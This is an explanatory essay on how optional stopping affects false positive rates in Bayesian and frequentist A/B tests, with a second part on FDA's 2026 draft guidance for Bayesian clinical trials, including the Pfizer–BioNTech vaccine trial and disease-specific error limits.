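The planned three-week comparison has a false positive rate of 5% if the analyst calculates z once, at the end. Suppose the manager instead checks z every week and announces a winner as soon as it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the pages are equally good, the first check produces a false winner 5% of the time, and the second and third checks add more. In some of the tests stopped early, z would have returned to within 1.96 by the end of the third week.

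Sanborn and Hills, in *Frequentist implications of optional stopping on Bayesian hypothesis tests*, tabulate how quickly this adds up:

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The manager's three looks more than double the false positive rate. Later looks add less, because each one mostly covers visitors the analyst has already counted, but the rate keeps rising. If the pages are equal, z has the same spread after a million visitors as after a thousand, and it keeps changing as visitors arrive, so given unlimited time it will cross any fixed cut-off.

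David Robinson, then a data scientist at Stack Exchange, simulated the problem in R-bloggers' *Is Bayesian A/B Testing Immune to Peeking?* He gave the old and new versions of a feature the same click rate of 0.1% and ran each test for 20 days, with about 10,000 views a day. On the last day, 5.34% of the tests had a p-value below 0.05, which is about what the theory predicts. But the p-value had fallen below 0.05 at some point in 22.68% of the tests, and an experimenter who stopped as soon as that happened would have announced a difference in all of those tests.

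Several advocates of Bayesian testing had written that their method did not have this problem, so Robinson simulated it too. This time the new version was always slightly worse, with a click rate of 0.09%, and the simulated experimenter adopted it if its expected loss fell below 0.001 percentage points. When the experimenter decided on day 20, they adopted the worse version 2.5% of the time. Checking every day and stopping at the first opportunity raised this to 11.8%.

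### Why the posterior is the same whenever one stops

The claim of immunity comes from the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information the data provide about a parameter. Two results with proportional likelihoods therefore support the same conclusions. In the tea tasting, if the lady gets each cup right with probability θ, the probability of five correct cups followed by a mistake is θ⁵ × (1 − θ), whether the researcher planned to serve six cups or to stop at the first mistake.

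The same reasoning applies to a manager who checks the web pages every week. A stopping rule returns "stop" or "continue" based on the counts so far, not on δ, so it multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every value of δ. That factor cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior to add up to 1. In a 1963 paper, the psychologist Ward Edwards and two colleagues concluded that researchers may "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven", or until they run out of money or patience.

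The posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but Robinson's experimenter still made more mistakes by stopping early. Both can be true because they describe different groups of tests.

### Errors among true nulls, and errors among rejections

A simulation from Microsoft shows both effects. In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) simulated 100,000 tests of up to 100 observations each. Half had no effect and half had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The simulated analyst rejected the null hypothesis if the Bayes factor against it was at least 9, which with even prior odds means a posterior probability of at least 90% for the effect.

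| | One look, after 100 observations | A look after every observation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of no-effect tests that rejected | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Share of real-effect tests that rejected | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 3.7% | 9% |

The first row shows the false positive rate, which more than tripled with constant checking. The last row shows the share of positive verdicts that are false. A posterior probability of 90% allows for 10% of them to be false, and both versions stayed within that limit. The share was lower than it had to be with a single look because many of those tests ended with Bayes factors far above 9. When the analyst could stop as soon as the Bayes factor reached 9, the tests needed only about 55 observations on average.

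The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had made a similar argument two years earlier in *Optional stopping* (2014). He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and calculated the posterior odds for each. Among the experiments whose odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 came from the no-effect group and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The odds still matched the observed ratio when he stopped each experiment as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, with a limit of 25 observations. They matched even when he stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, a rule that gave 11.5% false positives.

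In a summary of Rouder's paper, Etz explains that people go wrong in checking a Bayesian method by simulation when they fix a hypothesis as true and count how often the Bayes factor is misleading, as they would for a significance test. To check posterior odds, they should instead collect all the runs with a given Bayes factor and count how many came from each hypothesis.

Deng and colleagues also proved that the match holds for stopping rules in general, using the reasoning behind Wald's two boundaries. Every sequence of data that stops a test with a Bayes factor of K is K times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. A test is therefore K times as likely to end with that Bayes factor when the alternative is true as when the null is true.

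The proof has conditions that real teams often break. The stopping rule may use only the data collected so far. An analyst breaks this condition by searching the earlier weeks for a more favourable date after failing to reject at the planned end. The Bayes factor must use all the data collected so far, so the proof doesn't cover a team that keeps revising a feature until one version wins and then analyses only the last test. The prior odds also have to be right, which is much harder to check.

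The error rate a company should care about depends on its situation. Deng and colleagues prefer the false positive rate where a single wrong rejection has serious consequences, as in a clinical trial, and the share of rejections that are wrong for a platform that runs many tests and builds on small gains. Wagenmakers and Gronau go further in Bayesian Spectacles' *Error Rate Schmerror Rate*, arguing that once the data are in, only the probability of error in the case at hand matters. In their example, nine of ten people at a convention say the rooms are too cold. The p-value for "people are evenly split" is 0.021, but with even prior odds the posterior probability of an even split is still about 10%. The posterior probability is more useful for deciding whether to turn up the heating, as long as the even prior odds were sensible.

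### Calibrated for which prior?

In Rouder's simulations, the effects came from the same prior that the analyst used. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, asked what happens when the effects come from a different distribution. They used a default prior popular in psychology, the Cauchy distribution, which is a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. In their example of a new fertiliser for corn, this prior implies a probability of more than one in twenty that the corn will grow at least six metres taller.

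They then fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations, well within the range that is plausible under the prior. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, and much further off when the experimenter could stop at odds of 10 to 1. In tests that stopped early, the odds were stronger than the results justified.

A Bayesian can correctly reply that averages over the prior were never supposed to hold for one fixed effect. De Heide and Grünwald accept that people who really believe their priors may stop collecting data whenever they like, but they doubt that many users believe them. Under one standard prior for a coin's bias, the coin is about ten times as likely to land the same way nearly every time as to be almost exactly fair. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. Most of the Bayesians de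 Heide and Grünwald asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use that prior in a test.

Some default priors also change with the design of the experiment. If a researcher planned to grow 40 pots of wheat but looks at the results after 23, it isn't clear whether she should use the prior for 23 pots or the one for 40, so the theorem has no single prior to apply to.

Robinson's 11.8% has the same explanation as the fertiliser result. His prior allowed either version to be better, but in every simulated test the new one was worse. When he drew both click rates from the prior instead, the average loss stayed below the tolerance even with daily checks. The checks did bring the loss closer to the tolerance, and they still increased the number of harmful changes that were accepted.

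### Spotify's comparison of stopping rules

Web-testing tools often use a flat prior, which poorly describes the effects of most redesigns. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, ran simulations in August 2026 to measure the consequences. They simulated tests with either no effect or an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and checked the results after every 50 observations per group, up to 5,000. A false positive here means declaring the new version better when there is no difference.

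| Stopping rule | False positives | Real effects found | Average observations per group when the effect was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value below 0.05, no correction | 30.3% | 100% | 185 |
| Flat prior, posterior probability above 95% | 30.3% | 100% | 185 |
| Flat prior, expected loss below 0.02 | 49.9% | 95.4% | 85 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.2 | 1.9% | 100% | 502 |
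| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.4 | 1.6% | 100% | 525 |

The first two rows are identical because, with a flat prior, they are the same rule. A team that switches to a Bayesian tool with a flat prior so it can check its results freely will see a more reassuring number but still have the same problem as before.

How reassuring this is depends on how many of the team's ideas work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes have this real effect and 700 have none. Using the 95% rule, the team would pick the 300 real improvements and about 212 false ones, so 41% of the winners would be no better than the old version, even though the tool had reported a probability above 95% for each. With Bayes-factor stopping, only about 13 winners, or 4% of the total, would be false. The likelihood principle doesn't help the team with the flat prior, because the posterior is correct only for someone who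 shares that prior.

The rate for expected loss is 50% because this rule continues until a wrong choice would do little harm and then picks whichever version is ahead, so if the two are equal it picks the new one half the time. Although anyone who counts those choices as false discoveries will find the rate alarming, they do no harm if the company loses nothing by switching between equal pages. The rule also needs only a sixth of the observations that Bayes-factor stopping does.

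To see whether the trade-off is worthwhile, Schultzberg and Frånberg compared the rules by regret. A wrong decision adds the size of the true effect to regret, and a right one adds nothing. Launching the new version always adds a further amount for maintenance and complexity, even when launching is the right decision. In these simulations, 70% of changes had no effect, and the effects of the rest varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the amount added for launching was zero, expected-loss stopping had the lowest regret.

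The ranking reversed at a launch cost of only about 0.003 standard deviations, roughly 2% of a typical real effect. Above that, a lenient Bayes-factor rule with a threshold of 2 did better because it launched 18% of the new versions instead of half. At higher costs, stricter rules did better still. The sceptic expects a typical difference of 0.24 percentage points between two pages. If the same 2% ratio held for the company, a launch cost of about one order a week would reverse the ranking.

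This is strong evidence against using Stucchio's rule as it stands for anything that needs upkeep. It is weaker evidence against decision theory, because the rule minimised a loss function that left out the launch cost. An analyst who included that cost, as one should with page B's maintenance, would also launch fewer useless changes. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that for many cost functions the best stopping rule is close to a Bayes-factor threshold. In those cases, a team that chooses its costs also sets its error rates, and ends up with much the same rule as a team that chooses error rates by thinking about costs.

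They also tested Bayes-factor stopping against group sequential testing, the frequentist method that VWO has adapted for its tool. With up to 1,000 observations per group and 14 looks, the frequentist method found 99.6% of real effects after an average of 430 observations. The Bayes factor found 94.1% after an average of 405, with only 1.1% false positives. The Bayes factor's main practical advantage is that nobody has to commit to a maximum sample size.

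In *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing*, a post on its engineering blog, Spotify explains why it still uses frequentist tests. People across the company plan experiments together and read each other's results. A second kind of analysis would need its own planning, monitoring and interpretation, and Spotify thinks the benefit is too small to justify that. It calls the likelihood principle correct but "a narrow guarantee", because a valid posterior doesn't by itself limit how many useless features reach users. It also hasn't seen anyone make a worse product decision by reading a confidence interval as a statement of probability.

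According to the post, one Bayesian method does have a real advantage. It combines Bayes-factor stopping with a prior estimated from the company's past experiments. This prior shrinks exaggerated results and can limit the share of false discoveries, but estimating it requires a large, representative archive, sometimes more than 200 experiments. In one of Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, with ten metrics per experiment, the correct prior gave false positives in about 7% of experiments. A prior estimated from an archive of winning experiments gave them in about 20%, however large the archive was.

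These reasons are mostly about running an organisation, and a small team with one analyst could reasonably decide differently. Stack Exchange had made a similar decision in 2015. Robinson worried that each department would need its own priors, and that developers would waste months following up features that had "won" without improving anything.

### Why the Bayes factor can be checked every day

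A result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 explains why Bayes-factor stopping keeps its false positive rate low. The result follows from how the Bayes factor changes as each visitor arrives.

Compare the null hypothesis that page B converts at 5% with the alternative that it converts at 5.5%. Each visitor who converts multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.055 ÷ 0.05 = 1.1. Each visitor who doesn't multiplies it by 0.945 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.995. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

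0.05 × 1.1 + 0.95 × 0.995 = 1

The Bayes factor therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. It goes up and down, but its average stays at 1 no matter how the gambler decides when to stop. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Now suppose the analyst stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 20, or on some final date if it never does. Let q be the probability of reaching 20 when the null hypothesis is true. Those tests end with a Bayes factor of at least 20, and the others end with at least zero, so the average is at least 20 × q. But the average is 1, so

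q ≤ 1 ÷ 20 = 5%

The final date can be as late as we like, so the bound holds however long the test runs and however often anyone checks it. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. When the alternative covers a range of effects, the Bayes factor is a prior-weighted average of many such fair games, which is also a fair game.

The bound therefore holds for any prior whose total probability is 1, even a badly chosen one. A flat prior over the whole number line doesn't meet this condition. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, halving or doubling the prior's standard deviation left the false positive rate between 1.6% and 1.9%, though the tests took up to 12% longer.

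The hypothesis that the two web pages convert equally doesn't specify their shared conversion rate, so it is a family of hypotheses, and the proof needs the average to be at most 1 under each of them. De Heide and Grünwald point out that no prior for the shared rate makes the result exact when comparing two proportions. With thousands of visitors, the normal approximation should be close enough, but a small trial would need a method designed for this problem.

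Being able to check at any time also requires stronger evidence. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 points, page B would need a lead of about 118 conversions after one week for a Bayes factor of 20, compared with 62 for the significance test with a single look. If both pages kept their first-week conversion rates, the Bayes factor would pass 20 near the end of the fourth week, while the planned test would have rejected the null hypothesis just after the third week.

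### When the stakes change after the data arrive

A false positive rate of 5% is useful only if the company knew before the test what it would do after rejecting the null hypothesis, and often it decides that later. Peter Grünwald gives the example of a vaccine trial whose organisers planned to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine proved effective enough. The p-value is tiny and the virus is spreading faster than expected, so officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40. If the vaccine works poorly, vaccinating this larger group is a much more serious mistake than the one the trial's α was meant to limit.

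Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows how badly this can go with p-values. Suppose officials accept an average loss of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A programme that would lose 20 in that case is acceptable with α = 0.05, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. But suppose the results influence which programme is on offer. If p is between 0.02 and 0.05, it is the original one. Between 0.001 and 0.02, it is a larger one that would lose 100, and below 0.001 it is one for the whole population that would lose 500. If officials go ahead whenever p is below 0.05, their average loss under the null hypothesis is

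0.03 × 20 + 0.019 × 100 + 0.001 × 500 = 3

This is three times the limit. They could be stricter and require the p-value times the loss to be at most 1. That would rule out the larger programme when p is above 0.01, but the average loss would still be 2.

Grünwald's remedy is the e-value, which is any statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. A Bayes factor against an exact null hypothesis is one example. Officials may then choose any action whose loss under the null hypothesis is no more than the e-value times their limit.

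The guarantee holds because the loss under the null hypothesis is at most the e-value times the limit, whatever the data and however the options came about. The e-value averages at most 1, so the loss averages at most the limit. Grünwald also proves a converse, which resembles Wald's complete class theorems. If a rule has this guarantee and no other rule with the guarantee improves on it, then it amounts to choosing actions with an e-value in this way.

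Suppose the company will accept an average loss of ten orders if the pages are equal. With the first week's Bayes factor of 1.3, it can take actions that would lose up to 13 orders if the pages are equal. If the conversion rates held for four weeks, the Bayes factor would be about 24 and the limit would rise to about 240 orders, even for a project nobody had thought of when the test began.

According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), p-values are still safe for simpler problems, where there are only two possible decisions and the losses are fixed in advance. E-values are also less precise. In one of Grünwald's examples, a 95% interval built from them is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one. For many standard problems, nobody has yet developed a good e-value. The analyst must also choose the e-value before seeing the data.

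A Bayesian who trusts the prior doesn't need an e-value, because the posterior can be combined with a loss function chosen after the data are seen. The e-value is for people who don't want their protection against losses to depend on a prior. But it limits only the losses that occur when the null hypothesis is true, so the company can use it to decide which actions carry an acceptable risk, but not which action is best.

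*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) applies frequentist guarantees to the recommendation itself. The analyst recommends an action and provides a certificate, an upper limit on the action's loss that is correct at least 95% of the time. To do this, the analyst takes a 95% confidence interval, finds each action's worst loss within it and recommends the action whose worst loss is smallest. For the first week's data, the interval runs from −0.12 to 1.12 points. The worst loss is 0.12 points for page B and 1.12 for page A, so the analyst recommends B and certifies a loss of at most 0.12 points, or 24 orders a week. Andrews and Chen prove that, for any certified decision, applying this method to some confidence set gives a certificate at least as tight.

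The certificate helps a manager who can't check the analysis. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the manager has a safe alternative with a known loss of C. If the manager follows the recommendation only when the certificate is at most C, the loss can exceed C only when the certificate is wrong. That happens at most 5% of the time, and the loss is then at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most C + 0.05 × (1 − C). If C is 0.10, the expected loss is at most 0.145.

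This certificate assumes that the test was planned to last one week. If the company could have stopped the test at any time, the analyst needs an interval that remains valid under constant checking, such as the values of δ that a Bayes factor of 20 wouldn't reject. With the same prior width as before, that interval runs from −0.68 to 1.68 points. The recommendation is still B, but the certified loss rises from 24 orders a week to 136.

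### Simulating a rule before using it

Most companies use rules that no theorem covers exactly. They may combine a tolerance with a minimum duration, a 95% threshold and a deadline. Even Wagenmakers and Gronau, who have little interest in error rates once the data are in, recommend calculating them at the planning stage. For the two web pages, the analyst can do it in an afternoon:

1. Write the whole rule down, including the prior, the dates of the looks, the earliest and latest stopping dates, and what happens if the test reaches the deadline without a result.
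2. Simulate tests with no effect. Give both pages a conversion rate of 5%, generate 10,000 visitors per page for each week, and apply the rule at every look. Record which page it chooses and when.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the rule declares B better. With that many runs, an estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.
4. Check the program on a rule with a known answer. The two-sided 5% test should find a difference in about 5% of these simulations with one look and 11% with three.
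5. Simulate tests with a real effect. Set B's rate to 5.5%, then to 5.1%, and then to 4.8% to see how often a harmful page gets through. Record how often the rule chooses correctly, how long it takes and how far the estimated gain at stopping exceeds the true one. Rules that stop on a high result tend to exaggerate.
6. Draw a new true difference from the prior for each test. Among the tests that end with a posterior probability of about 95%, B should be better in about 95%. The average loss should also be below the tolerance.
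7. Repeat the sixth step with true differences from a different distribution, while the simulated analyst keeps the original prior. For instance, make 70% of the differences exactly zero, or make the real ones half as large as the prior suggests.

If the rule does badly, the analyst can change the threshold or the number of looks and rerun the simulation. This has to happen before the real test starts, because an analyst who adjusts the rule after seeing the counts is no longer using the procedure that was simulated.

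## Agreeing on a standard of proof with a regulator

A company that tests its own web pages bears the consequences of its own mistakes. But if a drug company wins approval for an ineffective drug, it gains while patients and insurers bear the losses. The regulator still has to approve or reject the drug, and relies mostly on data and analysis from the company seeking approval.

A limit on false positives protects the regulator even if it doesn't know what the company believes about its drug. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a company and a trial costs $100 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect only $25 million back, so it has no reason to run the trial. If the chance were 15%, it could expect $150 million, and the trial would be a good investment. The protection is weaker when trials are cheap. A $20 million trial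 would be profitable on average even with a 2.5% limit.

Priors are contentious for the same reason. The company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, it can choose which earlier studies to emphasise, and an optimistic prior makes approval easier. The analyst comparing the two web pages has much less to gain from a prior that favours page B, because it would mislead the analyst's own employer.

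### Three ways to set the threshold

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations on this problem, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. They mainly cover trials whose central conclusion about a drug or vaccine comes from a Bayesian analysis. They aren't binding, and FDA explains that even the word "should" means only that it recommends something. According to an FDA press release, the agency had promised the industry such a document in an agreement about the fees companies pay for reviews.

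A conventional trial must usually keep its one-sided false positive rate at or below 0.025. The rate is one-sided because only a benefit counts as success. If the trial has several important outcomes, the limit applies to the chance of at least one false positive among them.

A Bayesian trial can use a different criterion:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the posterior probability the company must reach. FDA describes three ways of choosing a and c.

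One approach is calibration, in which the company usually sets a at zero and adjusts c until the false positive rate is 0.025. With a flat prior and a single analysis, c is 0.975. For complicated designs, the company finds c by simulation. FDA considers calibration suitable when the Bayesian method is used to run a complex adaptive trial, which can change course as data arrive, rather than to combine evidence from several sources. It also considers calibration useful when the prior expresses a lack of relevant information. According to Berry Consultants' *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, most Bayesian trials at FDA have so far used calibration.

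Another option is to read the posterior directly as a probability. If the drug has a 0.98 probability of working, it has a 0.02 probability of not working, and the regulator has to judge whether 0.02 is small enough for the disease. The FDA thinks this can suit trials that draw on outside data, if the prior accurately sums up what people knew beforehand.

The company can also derive the threshold from the consequences of the decision. In the simplest version, it sets the threshold high enough for the benefit to outweigh the drug's risks. A fuller version assigns one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one, and minimises the expected loss. The FDA mentions the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments as possible factors, but doesn't specify which trials this approach suits best. In *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, Witold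 Więcek (2026) welcomed the idea but noted that the guidance covers losses in a single paragraph, and he found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial on it.

### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial

The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine shows how calibration works. Researchers randomly assigned about 43,500 volunteers to the vaccine or a placebo and counted the COVID-19 cases in each group. Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine lowers the risk of disease.

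With two equal groups, the analysis needs only one unknown quantity, θ, the probability that a given case comes from the vaccinated group. A useless vaccine has a θ of 0.5, and in general

θ = (1 − efficacy) ÷ (2 − efficacy)

FDA had told vaccine developers that it wanted an estimated efficacy of at least 50% and a confidence interval entirely above 30%. Pfizer and BioNTech used 30% as the smallest efficacy that would count (the a in FDA's formula), which gives a θ of 0.41.

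Their prior for θ was Beta(0.700102, 1), with the oddly precise first parameter chosen to put the mean at 0.41. The prior carries about as much information as two cases of COVID-19. It implies a 54% probability that efficacy is above 30% and a 38% probability that the vaccine is useless or harmful.

The original plan allowed for interim looks after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis at 164. The posterior probability that efficacy was above 30% had to exceed 99.5% at an interim look or 98.6% at the final analysis. The company chose these thresholds so that a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30% would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing over the whole trial. If the final analysis were the only one, such a vaccine would pass about 1.2% of the time, which left room under the 2.5% limit for the interim looks. A vaccine would pass the final analysis if at most 53 of the 164 cases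 were in the vaccinated group, an observed efficacy of at least about 52%.

The company later dropped the first planned look, and the vaccine passed its first interim analysis in November 2020, at 94 cases. Polack and colleagues reported the final analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that December. Of 170 cases, 8 were in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives a Beta(8.7, 163) posterior. The researchers estimated the efficacy at 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6% and a probability of more than 99.99% that it was above 30%. If the efficacy had been only 30%, about 70 of the 170 cases would have been in the vaccinated group.

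A frequentist analysis would have led to the same conclusion, and no reasonable prior would have changed it. The trial is good evidence that a regulator can accept a Bayesian analysis for a major decision, but weak evidence that a regulator will accept a Bayesian standard of proof, because the 2.5% limit determined the thresholds.

### Borrowing evidence from earlier trials

The choice of standard matters more when the prior contains real information. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg in adults, with a standard error of 1. The drug's maker now wants approval for children, but can recruit so few of them that the standard error will be 2.

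If the company uses the adult result at full strength as its prior, the probability of benefit is above 99.99% before the first child enrols. With a threshold of 97.5%, the trial would succeed even if the children's blood pressure rose by an average of 7 mmHg. The FDA warns against this and recommends discounting, which means giving the adult data less weight. The company could keep the prior centred on a fall of 4 mmHg but widen its standard deviation to 4 mmHg. The probability of benefit then starts at 84%, and an average fall of 3.4 mmHg in the children's trial is enough to raise it to 97.5%, compared with 3.9 mmHg without the adult data.

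If the drug does nothing in children, this trial has a 4.5% chance of succeeding, nearly twice the usual limit. But FDA points out that in a Bayesian framework, the relevant false positive rate is the share of successful trials in which the drug doesn't work. If the discounted prior is right, that share is about 0.3%.

The 0.3% depends on the prior, so FDA wants companies to repeat such calculations with true effects drawn from a range of other priors, called "design priors". Suppose nine out of ten such drugs do nothing in children and the tenth lowers blood pressure by 5.6 mmHg. About 32% of successes would then be false, compared with 22% under the usual rule. Whether the borrowing looks very safe or rather risky therefore depends on which prior is assumed, and the children's trial alone can't show which is right.

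For trials that don't calibrate to the false positive rate, FDA also asks for Bayesian power (the probability of success averaged over a prior) and the expected error of the estimated effect. Calibrated trials need the conventional checks, including the false positive rate, power and the accuracy of estimates. The company has to run these under a range of plausible assumptions, such as different rates of illness in the control group and different recruitment speeds.

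FDA's rules for informative priors address the worry about selective evidence:

- Before searching for earlier studies, the company should decide which ones will qualify. It should then account for those it leaves out.
- It should include evidence that casts doubt on the drug.
- It should report how many patients' worth of information the prior contributes, known as its effective sample size.
- It should simulate what happens when the new data contradict the prior.
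- It should plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, much as Goligher and colleagues did for EOLIA.

The FDA advises against using the increase in the false positive rate to measure how much a prior contributes. That rate is calculated assuming there is no effect, whereas the prior makes an effect probable. Some methods also borrow less from the old data when the new data differ from them, so the prior's influence varies with the result.

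The company and the regulator may still disagree. Sewell (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, recommends a policy of "Let the data decide" for two parties with opposing interests. One way to do this is a mixture prior, which FDA also describes. Suppose the regulator's prior is centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, the company insists on using the adult result without discounting it, and each prior gets half the weight. If the children's blood pressure falls by 4 mmHg, Bayes' theorem raises the weight of the company's prior to 77%. If it doesn't change, the weight falls to 20%. An exaggerated prior loses influence when the data contradict it, so both sides have some reason to be realistic. They still have to agree on the starting weights, which FDA calls the main difficulty with this method.

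### A different error rate for each disease

A loss function would let the standard of proof vary from one disease to another. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated how much it would vary.

They looked for the false positive rate that would minimise the expected harm to patients. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The main inputs were the harm from side effects, the number of patients and the severity of each disease, based on a 2010 study of death and disability in the United States. They assumed that a new drug had an even chance of working. Their calculation also covers trial size, because a larger trial leads to fewer errors but requires more patients.

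The best one-sided false positive rate for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual limit. The best rate for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lenient for that disease.

The cost-ratio calculation from the web pages gives a rough idea of why the rates differ so much. If a trial has 90% power at the usual 2.5% limit and the drug has even odds of working, that limit is right for someone who thinks approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. For the same trial and drug, a 25% limit is right for someone who thinks rejecting a good drug is about 20 times as bad as approving a useless one. Many people with pancreatic cancer would probably be closer to the second view.

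The assumption of even odds is the easiest input to challenge. If only one in ten candidate drugs works, the losses that justified a 25% limit would justify a limit of only about 9%. Keeping it at 25% would mean that more than two thirds of approved drugs were useless.

The rule would also change the odds that a candidate drug works. At a 25% limit, the company with the $100 million trial could expect $250 million from a drug it knew to be useless. More companies would submit such drugs, a smaller share of candidates would work, and the best limit would fall. A calculation that treats the supply of drugs as fixed leaves this out, and that omission seems to me a more serious problem than any one of its numbers.

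Mistaken approvals are also harder to undo than mistaken rejections. Harrell observed in *p-values and Type I Errors are Not the Probabilities We Need* that a rejected treatment can get a second chance when better data arrive, while regulators find it difficult to withdraw a drug that is safe but ineffective. A second chance doesn't help patients who die before it comes, so this objection is stronger for prostate cancer than for pancreatic cancer.

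The last difficulty is deciding whose losses to use. A commenter on a post by Lizzie, a contributor to Gelman's statistics blog, said that defining a utility function often sets off an "intractable political debate" about priorities, whereas with the usual methods analysts can build in their own decisions unnoticed. A fixed limit of 2.5% avoids the debate but still favours some patients over others. The exact figures for the two cancers depend too much on the inputs to serve as rules. There is a much stronger case for a more lenient limit when a disease is lethal and has no treatment, because it rests only on the judgement that rejecting an effective drug does more harm in such cases.

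### Should Bayesian trials have to meet a false positive limit?

Harrell has long argued against judging Bayesian trials by their false positive rate, because that rate doesn't measure what he calls regulator's regret. He adds that after a trial, people can't know they have made a Type I error unless they know the effect is exactly zero, and if they knew that, they didn't need the trial. His slides *What Does a Bayesian Owe a Frequentist?* compare error rates to the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test, which describe how the test performs in people whose diagnosis is already known, and which a doctor doesn't need if they can estimate the probability of disease directly.

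Harrell also thinks that combining the two standards causes confusion. His example in *Wedding Bayesian and Frequentist Designs Created a Mess* (2023) is a trial of bronchial thermoplasty, a treatment for severe asthma that destroys some of the muscle in the airways. To allow for interim looks at the data, the main outcome needed a posterior probability of 96.4%, rather than the 95% used for other outcomes. It reached 96.0%. Under the Pfizer–BioNTech thresholds, a posterior probability of 99% would likewise have failed at an interim look but passed at the end. Someone who accepts the prior and the model has no reason to be less confident in the vaccine at the interim look.

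There is also a mathematical objection to calibrating trials that borrow evidence, because calibration would cancel the borrowing. To lower the false positive rate of the children's trial from 4.5% to 2.5%, the company would have to raise c from 97.5% to 98.6%. The trial would then need an average fall of 3.9 mmHg, exactly what it would need without the adult data. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support FDA's willingness to drop the limit for informative priors, because the assumption of no effect may already conflict with what people know. They see no compelling reason to drop the limit for noninformative priors.

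The first argument for a limit is the conflict of interest, because a posterior probability protects the public only if the company's prior is sound. One commenter on Więcek's post wanted FDA to call the remaining chance of ineffectiveness a "state of belief", so that nobody would mistake it for an error rate. Another, more sympathetic to Bayesian methods, pointed out that FDA has to be consistent across companies and years, even though its reviewers change and have different priors. A fixed limit makes such consistency easier.

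A limit also matters when the company can look at the data repeatedly. In *Frank Harrell on why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), Harrell stresses that Bayesian and frequentist conclusions can diverge severely in such trials, and he sees this as a reason to stop using the frequentist standard. A regulator could draw the opposite conclusion, because in Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation, an analyst with a flat prior who frequently checked the data declared a winner in 30% of the tests where there was no effect.

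The argument for a limit is therefore strongest when the prior contains little real information, because calibration then discards little and guards against stopping a trial when the results happen to look favorable. It is weakest when good earlier trials exist, because the limit discards their evidence. FDA sensibly treats the two cases differently, but many priors fall between them, and a company needs FDA's agreement to avoid calibration.

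Most of the requests for changes concern that uncertainty. The docket had received 53 comments, according to congress.wiki, and the comment period closed in March 2026. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked FDA to clarify when it expects calibration and when it will accept a posterior probability without it. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, made a similar request. The drugmaker EMD Serono wanted rules for interim decisions in trials without calibration. PhRMA, the main pharmaceutical lobby group, asked FDA to state that Bayesian methods aren't just for children and rare diseases, and to require less paperwork for noninformative priors.

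Other commenters were more concerned about the borrowed data. The American Academy of Pediatrics argued that adult results may be relevant to a teenager but much less so to a small child. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, asked for advice on correcting biases in data collected outside randomised trials. It also warned that some companies can't hand over complete datasets for legal or commercial reasons, which would make it harder for FDA to check their priors.

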